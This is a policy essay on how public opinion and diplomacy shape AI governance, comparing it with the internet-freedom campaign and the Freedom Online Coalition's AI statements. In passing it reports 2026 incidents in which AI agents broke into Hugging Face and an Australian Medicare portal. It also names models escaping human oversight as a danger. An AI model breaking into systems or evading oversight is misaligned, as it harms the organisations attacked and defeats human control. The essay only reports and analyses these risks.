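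The usual explanation for the gap between public opinion and AI policy is that voters give the issue low priority. In an American survey from the first year of ChatGPT, about 70 per cent of adults wanted AI regulated much as the government regulates food and drugs, while 72 per cent said they worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives. Worry has probably risen since then, but a voter can sincerely favour AI rules and still choose a candidate because of rents, hospitals or immigration. Ministers lose few votes by ignoring such a voter. They hear much more from the companies and defence officials whom the rules would burden, and who do base decisions on them.

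### What a few points would mean for a government

Suppose a democracy with 20 million voters is deciding whether to sign an AI treaty, which 55 per cent of voters favour and 45 per cent oppose. The treaty will decide how one million of them vote, and this group splits the same way as everyone else. Signing therefore wins the government 550,000 votes and loses it 450,000.

Suppose a foreign leader visits to promote the treaty, and support rises by 2.3 points. That is a generous assumption, since 2.3 points is the average effect on a leader's own approval, not on support for a policy. Alternatively, suppose the visit persuades nobody, but an incident doubles the number of people who care enough to vote on the subject.

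| | Support for signing | People who vote on it | Votes won | Votes lost | Net gain from signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 55% | 1,000,000 | 550,000 | 450,000 | 100,000 |
| After a persuasive visit | 57.3% | 1,000,000 | 573,000 | 427,000 | 146,000 |
| After an incident that doubles attention | 55% | 2,000,000 | 1,100,000 | 900,000 | 200,000 |

The visit changes the minds of 460,000 people but improves the government's position by only 46,000 votes, less than a quarter of one per cent of the electorate. If the effect fades in 20 days, as approval did in the study of visits, it will be gone by polling day unless the election is less than 20 days away. The government might not notice the change, because most national polls interview about 1,000 people, and a pollster would need more than 7,000 before the visit and as many again after it to detect a 2.3-point change reliably.

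Doubling the attention paid to the treaty has twice the effect of the visit, although it changes nobody's opinion. In a country where most people opposed the treaty, more attention would have the opposite effect, because it would make signing politically harder. A campaign should therefore try to raise the priority of a subject where most people already agree with it, as is mostly the case on AI safety, and persuade people where they don't.

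Small shifts can still be decisive. If the treaty went to a referendum with support at 49 per cent, a gain of 2.3 points would win it. A coalition government that depends on a small party may also respond to a change among that party's voters, even if the change would not show up in a national poll. Outside such cases, a government could cite a rise of this size in a speech but would have little reason to overrule its defence ministry because of it.

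Lundgren and Tallberg compare AI with nuclear power, where opinion about regulation has proved very sensitive to accidents. Their survey took place seven months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so it cannot show whether the break-ins of 2026 made AI a higher priority.

### From opinion to policy

The most direct test of whether foreign opinion changes foreign policy is another study by Goldsmith and Horiuchi, published in 2012. It combined opinion surveys from 58 countries with their governments' decisions in 2003, the year of the invasion of Iraq. Public opinion of American foreign policy had a large effect on how many troops a government committed to Iraq, even after allowing for the country's military and economic ties to the United States. It had only small effects on policy towards the International Criminal Court and on votes in the UN General Assembly. They concluded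 that foreign opinion matters when the public cares about the issue.

Iraq was front-page news in 2003, but most decisions about AI rules are more like General Assembly votes, which attract little public interest. The study also relies on correlation, so an unmeasured cause, such as long-standing anti-Americanism among both voters and politicians, could explain part of the result.

Research on US legislators suggests another reason why broad public opinion has little influence. CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025) describes a New York University study which found that state legislators respond to both their constituents and national politicians, and most of all to politically engaged partisans. They respond least to the sort of constituent who mildly agrees with a pollster that AI needs regulation. Similarly, research on the American debate about AI found that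 the public influenced policymakers' attention when it discussed the economic side of AI, but had no special influence on their attention to ethics.

### Officials as the audience

If the public rarely forces policymakers to act, a campaign might do better to write to them directly. According to the abstract of *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), Daniel and Kaylyn Schiff worked with a leading AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices about AI policy. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information, and the control emails only described the organisation. Expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent and stories by 34 per cent.

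These are relative increases. If 10 per cent of offices had engaged with the control email, 12.8 per cent would have engaged with information and 13.4 per cent with stories. The difference between the two is too small to base a strategy on. Officials are evidently as open to a good story as anyone else, although they are expected to want evidence. The Schiffs' account, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (LSE, 2024), adds that legislators of both parties engaged as much with ethical arguments as with economic ones.

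The experiment measured attention, the first of the six steps from attention to changed conduct, and did not track how legislators voted. The email also came from an organisation in the legislators' own country. The same email from a foreign embassy might provoke the suspicion that Rhee and colleagues describe.

Officials and their voters may want different things. Lundgren and Tallberg compared people with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs, the group from which most senior officials come, with everyone else. This group put safety ahead of innovation less strongly than others did, and preferred government to company control more strongly. A campaigner for AI safety who speaks only to officials therefore gains access but has a less sympathetic audience than the public. Speaking to officials about public authority over companies might work better.

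Past campaigns also suggest that officials are the main audience, even at events staged for the public. The early campaign on autonomous weapons and the Media Freedom Coalition both had their clearest effects on officials, the coalition mostly in private. In these cases, public opinion mattered mainly as something to cite. A diplomat who wants a treaty can use a poll to argue for it with colleagues at home. The poll only has to show a majority, and polls on AI regulation usually do.

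## Does the internet-freedom approach fit AI?

The internet-freedom approach fits some AI rules much better than others. Conferences, declarations and publicity can support rules against visible government actions, such as using AI to censor citizens, and can push companies to publish what they do about safety. These methods work much less well for rules that limit which systems anyone may build. Such rules need proof that rivals are complying, and the two countries that would give up most, the United States and China, are the hardest to pressure.

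### Lessons people draw from the internet

Most writers who compare AI with the internet are thinking of internet governance, which means running a shared network through common technical standards. Internet freedom was a narrower campaign against censorship and shutdowns. Many of the same people worked on both, but advice on how to run a network may not help restrain a government.

On the day the Bletchley summit opened, Komaitis (2023) argued in *Why Internet Governance Must Inform AI Governance* that many kinds of people should take part, poorer countries should be involved from the start, and civil society should have a voice. AI diplomacy has since followed much of this advice, yet governments have promised less on safety as more of them have taken part. Wider participation probably didn't cause this, since the change of government in Washington mattered more, but a fairer process evidently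 doesn't produce stricter rules by itself.

Pielemeier, Hickok and Kakkar (2026) examine an earlier precedent, the World Summit on the Information Society, which the UN held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. Two of them work for the Global Network Initiative, the alliance of companies and human rights groups that the Dutch foreign minister wanted to use as a model in 2009, and the third is at an Indian law university. In *As the UN Launches its Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, they credit the summit with admitting civil society, linking digital policy to development, and treating access as a matter of price, skills and local content as well as cables. They think governments were wise not to seek a global treaty or put the UN in charge of technical standards. They fault the process for producing few tangible results and no good way to hold anyone to account, and want the Global Dialogue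 to obtain ambitious commitments and track them in public.

Their praise is hard to reconcile with their criticism. The main body the summit produced, the yearly Internet Governance Forum, could not hold anyone to account, in large part because governments gave it no power to make decisions. Tracking voluntary promises in public is a reasonable compromise, but it works only on actors who care about their reputations and whose conduct outsiders can check.

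Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic protocols and later became a vice-president of Google, is more doubtful about the comparison. In the captions of the Internet Governance Forum's session *From Internet Openness to AI Openness* (2024), he says that "AI and the Internet are not the same thing". Digital Watch's *Bridging Internet AI Governance From Theory to Practice* (2025) reports the moderator Luca Belli crediting Cerf with calling them "two different beasts", but the 2024 captions show that Belli had used that phrase himself. Cerf's argument was that computers on the internet follow the same published standards, whereas AI developers build their models differently and treat the details as trade secrets. He warned against forcing the internet's virtues on AI and suggested that regulators start with particular uses and the risks they pose. Google sells AI and might prefer that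 kind of regulation, but Cerf's technical point is sound.

Vermeer's RAND report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024) gives the most useful answer, because that answer depends on what AI turns out to be like. The report compares nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering by whether each was dangerous, had military as well as civilian uses, cost a great deal to develop, and relied on physical resources that someone could control. Nuclear technology had all four features. The internet posed no obvious danger when engineers designed it, so the American government could fund the early work and then leave private bodies to run it.

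Vermeer concluded that the internet model would suit AI only if AI posed minimal risks. If AI is dangerous, expensive and dependent on equipment that governments can monitor, a model closer to the nuclear system would fit better. If it is dangerous but cheap to build, he would look to genetic engineering, where scientists and public bodies worked out shared rules. In 2024 he thought that scenarios of AI catastrophe were less detailed than those of nuclear war. That is still true, but after the break-ins of 2026 it would be hard to put the most advanced models in his "minimal risk" category.

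### Seven differences between the cases

The table compares the internet-freedom norm with proposed rules for the most advanced AI.

| Feature | Internet freedom | Advanced AI | Effect on the chances of an AI rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the rule asks | Governments stop censoring and cutting off networks | Companies and governments test, report and sometimes refrain from building | Mixed |
| Who must comply | Almost every government | A small number of developers, mostly in the United States and China | Fewer to persuade, but one refusal can defeat a limit |
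| Interest of leading companies | They gain open markets | They bear the cost, unless rivals bear more | Worse |
| Whether outsiders can see a breach | Usually | Rarely, except when a company fails to publish something | Worse |
| Natural supporters | Journalists, bloggers, activists | Unions, parents, churches, researchers, some AI staff | Wider support, less organised across borders |
| Powerful state sponsor | The United States, until 2026 | None that has stayed committed | Worse |
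| Speed of change | Slow, since a shutdown is still a shutdown | Fast | Worse |

Internet freedom required rulers to tolerate their critics, which some thought would weaken their hold on power. Most AI safety rules do not require such tolerance. A government that makes a developer test its models gains power over the developer and loses none over its citizens, which helps to explain why China could sign the Bletchley Declaration but never joined the Freedom Online Coalition. Governments become reluctant when a rule would reduce their military advantage or economic growth. Rules against AI surveillance and censorship are closer to the internet-freedom campaign because they require the same restraint from the same governments, and they will probably meet the same resistance.

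**Who must comply.** If 40 of 50 governments keep a promise not to cut off the internet, people in those 40 countries benefit whatever the other ten do. But if nine of ten developers keep a promise not to build a system that nobody could control, and the tenth builds it, the other nine have gained some time at best. Negotiation is easier because there are few leading developers, but that number would grow if dangerous models became cheap to train or a developer released one for anyone to download. American officials faced a similar problem when they restricted exports of strong encryption. Vermeer found that determined users obtained it anyway, because officials could not contain software and knowledge as they could equipment.

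**Interest of leading companies.** Google paid for internet-freedom conferences partly because an open internet was good for Google. Alejandro Pisanty, a Mexican specialist in internet governance, asked at the 2025 forum why OpenAI, Google or Meta would agree to limit themselves. One answer is that a company may accept a limit if its rivals have to accept it too, which fits Dario Amodei's proposal for legislation covering all the leading laboratories. A limit that doesn't apply to rivals can turn the industry against the policy. American software firms lost business to foreign competitors because of the encryption controls, according to Vermeer, and Washington dismantled most of the controls within a few years of a critical 1996 report by the National Academies.

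Outsiders can see breaches of internet freedom more easily than breaches of AI norms. When a government cuts off its network, engineers abroad can see the traffic fall within minutes. Freedom House also scores quieter restrictions every year, which gives diplomats evidence to quote. The Freedom Online Coalition's *Item 3* (2025), a statement to the UN Human Rights Council, cites Freedom House's record of yearly decline. Outsiders can't watch a company train a model in the same way. Australia's government took about three months to learn that an AI agent had breached its Medicare portal.

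Nuclear inspectors faced a similar difficulty. They could not inspect what physicists knew, so governments focused on fissile material, weapons tests and missiles. The closest equivalents for AI are large data centres and specialised chips, but inspecting them will help only as long as dangerous models require that hardware.

**Natural supporters.** Victims of censorship knew what had happened to them, and many wrote for a living. Keck and Sikkink found that campaigns do well when the chain from cause to injury is short, as it was with censorship. Nobody has yet suffered harm from a superintelligent system, but the people who want limits on AI are more varied than the supporters of internet freedom were. Signatories of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), on keeping humans in charge of AI, include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Parents RISE! and the Congress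 of Christian Leaders. Unions and churches have large memberships, which most digital-rights groups lack. But many of these organisations are American, so they can press Washington far more easily than Beijing.

Some of the older internet-freedom campaigners, who long asked governments to interfere less with the internet, have also called on them to halt frontier AI. According to Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026), the Nigerian group joined other members of IFEX, an international network of free-expression organisations, in calling for a worldwide moratorium.

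**State sponsor.** The United States could promote internet freedom without changing much at home because it already let its citizens say most of what they liked online. If it promoted limits on advanced AI, it would have to restrain its own leading companies. Other governments can make proposals but have less to give up. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called in September for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. The Dutch had also hosted the founding of the Freedom Online Coalition. Britain is now promoting the Manchester Compact, but given its refusal in Paris, its support has not been steady either.

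The response to Iran's 2022 protests shows what a powerful sponsor adds. Komaitis says the coalition's statement on the internet shutdowns there helped push technology companies to offer protesters ways around them, though he cites Iranian activists and no company. The US Treasury had also eased its sanctions that September so that companies could offer Iranians more internet services, a step no other coalition member could have taken.

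**Speed of change.** Egypt's internet shutdown in 2011 and Iran's in 2026 were the same kind of act, so campaigners could keep using the same norm, but a threshold for dangerous AI can go out of date between two summits. Vermeer cites the "Collingridge dilemma", named after the writer David Collingridge, who observed that a technology is easiest to change when its effects are hardest to foresee. Roxana Radu, another speaker at the 2025 forum, pointed out that people spent some thirty years building the internet's values into technical standards and daily practice, whereas principles for AI have multiplied without much of that work. A law can partly keep up with changes in AI by fixing the duty and leaving the details open. For example, it can require developers to publish their current thresholds and let a regulator revise what counts as adequate.

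### The Freedom Online Coalition's statement on AI

The Freedom Online Coalition has already applied its own methods to AI. In the *FOC Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2020), the coalition's 32 members worried most about governments using facial recognition and automated content moderation for repression. They called on states to refrain from such uses and to assess the risks of AI systems that public bodies buy. The statement largely applied the old norm to new technology. A later statement on governments' own use of AI (Freedom Online Coalition, 2024) urged them to disclose risks and offer remedies for harm.

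The Freedom Online Coalition's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2025) updates the 2020 text and asks more of companies. The Dutch and German governments and the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL) led the update and launched it at the Internet Governance Forum in Norway on 25 June 2025. The statement asks governments to encourage developers, and "where appropriate" require them, to check how their systems affect human rights and to show that they can reverse or deactivate a system if it causes unforeseen harm. It also asks governments and companies not to develop or export systems that could predictably undermine human rights. Other passages deal with disinformation, online abuse of women, under-represented languages and AI's energy use.

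The signatories do not mention biological weapons or models that escape human oversight, the two dangers ministers had named in Seoul a year earlier. Most of the calls to action begin with words such as "promote", "encourage" or "explore". The signatories set no deadlines and appoint nobody to check compliance.

Support was narrower than in 2020. Digital Watch's *Shaping Global AI Governance Through Multistakeholder Action* (2025) records 21 endorsements on the day of the launch, and the published list has 24 members plus Taiwan, an observer. Seventeen of the coalition's 41 current members are missing, including Japan, South Korea, Australia and Norway, which hosted the forum. Ghana is also missing, although the head of its cyber security authority spoke on the launch panel. The United States, then still a member, did not sign either. The drafters invited countries outside the coalition to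 endorse the text, but none is on the list. The fall from 32 to 24 partly reflects a change of procedure, because the 2020 statement was issued in the name of the whole coalition and a member with doubts could let it pass by staying silent.

There is little evidence that the AI statement has changed what governments or companies do. In its April fact sheet, the Freedom Online Coalition describes such statements as tools for diplomatic advocacy, national policy and coordination between ministries. Six months after the launch, ICNL's *Protecting Civic Freedoms through Digital Security and AI Governance* (2025) listed the statement among ICNL's global work, but the "tangible impact" it described was in Zambia and Malaysia, and it did not link that impact to the statement. The coalition's *Program of Action 2026* (2025) still listed "implementation and uptake" of the statement as something to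 work on.

The coalition next issued another statement, in July 2026, asking for the UN Global Dialogue to be open, inclusive and grounded in human rights law, according to CADE's *Freedom Online Coalition calls for rights-based AI governance at UN dialogue*. Media Rights Agenda's *Freedom Online Coalition Welcomes UN Global Dialogue on AI* reports that the appeal also addressed technology companies. So far the 2025 text has mainly led to more diplomacy, though less than a year and a half is a short time for a norm to affect conduct.

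At the launch, Ernst Noorman, the Dutch cyber ambassador, gave a better example of changed conduct. Biased automated systems for detecting welfare fraud had caused what he called one of the country's most painful human rights failures. The Netherlands responded with human rights impact assessments and a public register that now lists more than a thousand government algorithms. These reforms give Dutch diplomats some of the credibility that Nye thought came from admitting failure, but they are not evidence that the coalition's statements work, because a scandal at home led to them.

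Noorman also suggested that governments use their purchasing to make companies respect human rights. This is probably the most practical idea from the launch, since a company that breaks a contract can lose money, and each signatory could start without waiting for the others. The German ambassador announced that her government had doubled its funding for the coalition, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *Shaping Global AI Governance Through Multistakeholder Action* (2025).

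Switzerland is well placed to connect the coalition with the AI summits. It took over the coalition's chair from Estonia in January, according to the Freedom Online Coalition, and will host the Geneva summit in June 2027, about six months after its year as chair ends. Thomas Schneider, the Swiss ambassador who welcomed the role in *From New Delhi to Geneva* (2026), used to chair the committee that negotiated the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which binds the states that ratify it. In May his office helped host a workshop where people from five regions discussed what the summit should do (Global Network Initiative, *Collective Stewardship*, 2026). If governments outside the coalition endorse its AI statement or join the convention in Geneva, that will be better evidence of influence than another joint statement.

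### Three proposed rules, step by step

The six steps from attention to changed conduct give very different results for three rules that governments and campaigners have proposed.

| Step | Publish safety frameworks | Keep humans in control of nuclear decisions | Limit the development of superintelligent systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Achieved among officials and specialists | Mostly among officials and specialists | High and rising |
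| Framing | Companies and officials share the language of thresholds | Washington and Beijing both accept "human control" | Disputed: some see a danger to everyone, others a race or a trick by large companies |
| Public commitment | 16 companies in Seoul, and others later | The United States and China in 2024 | None by the leading developers or their governments |
| Peer pressure | Researchers score frameworks, and politicians cite the promise | Little in public | Petitions and lawsuits, but no promise to hold anyone to |
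| Adoption by an institution | Law in California and the EU, and in New York from January 2027 | No treaty | A bill in the US Congress, not passed |
| Changed conduct | Many companies publish, but few have changed their safeguards | None known, since both countries promised to continue existing practice | None known |

#### Publishing safety frameworks

Public diplomacy has already done most of what it can for this rule. It could still put pressure on companies that have signed but not published, especially those based where no law requires publication. A foreign ministry could raise the matter at the Geneva summit, and campaigners could name the companies. But a company can easily satisfy such critics by publishing a vague document.

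Getting a good framework and making a company follow it requires law and verification. A regulator can demand internal records and impose fines, and an evaluator with access to the company can compare the framework with what its staff do. Anthropic and OpenAI now admit evaluators voluntarily, but critics could not rely on such access unless legislators made it compulsory.

#### Keeping humans in control of nuclear decisions

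Most people already agree that a machine should not decide to launch a nuclear weapon. In 2022, Britain and France joined the United States in promising to keep humans in control of that decision. Diplomats could use public pressure to bring in the other nuclear states, especially Russia, which has the largest arsenal and was not part of the 2022 or 2024 texts. A public promise would also be more embarrassing to break.

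A promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons is close to impossible to verify, because no nuclear power will let a rival inspect the software in its command system. The norm therefore rests mainly on self-interest, since no leader would want to lose control over a nuclear war. Defining human control is harder. A commander who has a few minutes to approve a computer's recommendation is formally in control, but may in practice just follow its advice. Military officials would have to agree in private talks on how far AI may be used to detect attacks and suggest responses. Publicity could hinder those talks, since each side would be reluctant to describe its weaknesses.

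#### Limiting superintelligent systems

Persuasion matters more for this rule, but it would not be enough. Suppose two governments each score a world where both hold back at 3 and a world where both race at 1. Holding back alone scores 0. If racing alone scores 4, because the government that races expects to dominate, each government does better by racing whatever the other does.

Now suppose scientists and diplomats convince both governments that the winner could not control the system either, so that racing alone scores only 2. Holding back becomes the better choice if the other side does the same, but each government has to guess whether it will. If the chance that the other holds back is *p*, holding back scores 3*p* on average and racing scores 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better only when *p* is more than one half. The scores are invented, but they illustrate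 the different roles of persuasion, which can make winning less attractive, and inspection, which can make each side confident enough that the other is complying.

Scientists have limited their own research before without inspectors. In the early 1970s leading geneticists voluntarily halted certain experiments that combined the DNA of different organisms, because they feared that modified microbes might cause cancer. About 140 people, including journalists and five Soviet scientists, met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and agreed that the research could resume under restrictions. Vermeer attributes their success to a small research community and a narrow set of technical questions. When a Chinese scientist announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, leading scientists could not agree on another moratorium. By then the field was larger, more money was at stake and many of the questions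 were ethical.

AI looks more like genetics in 2018. Vermeer notes that even many signatories of the 2023 call for a pause kept working on AI. He thought a serious incident could change this if trusted organisations were ready to turn alarm into agreed rules. The break-ins caused alarm, but neither the US nor the Chinese government has proposed a limit on development or a way to verify compliance with one.

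Supporters of a limit would also need something to offer in return. Vermeer suggests that an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, should assure countries that they can share AI's benefits without building their own laboratories. Judging by the New Delhi summit, many governments would value that offer. The United States and China could make it, but other countries would believe them only if they first let inspectors into their own data centres. American politicians and the Chinese leadership would make that decision, and foreign opinion has so far had little influence on either.
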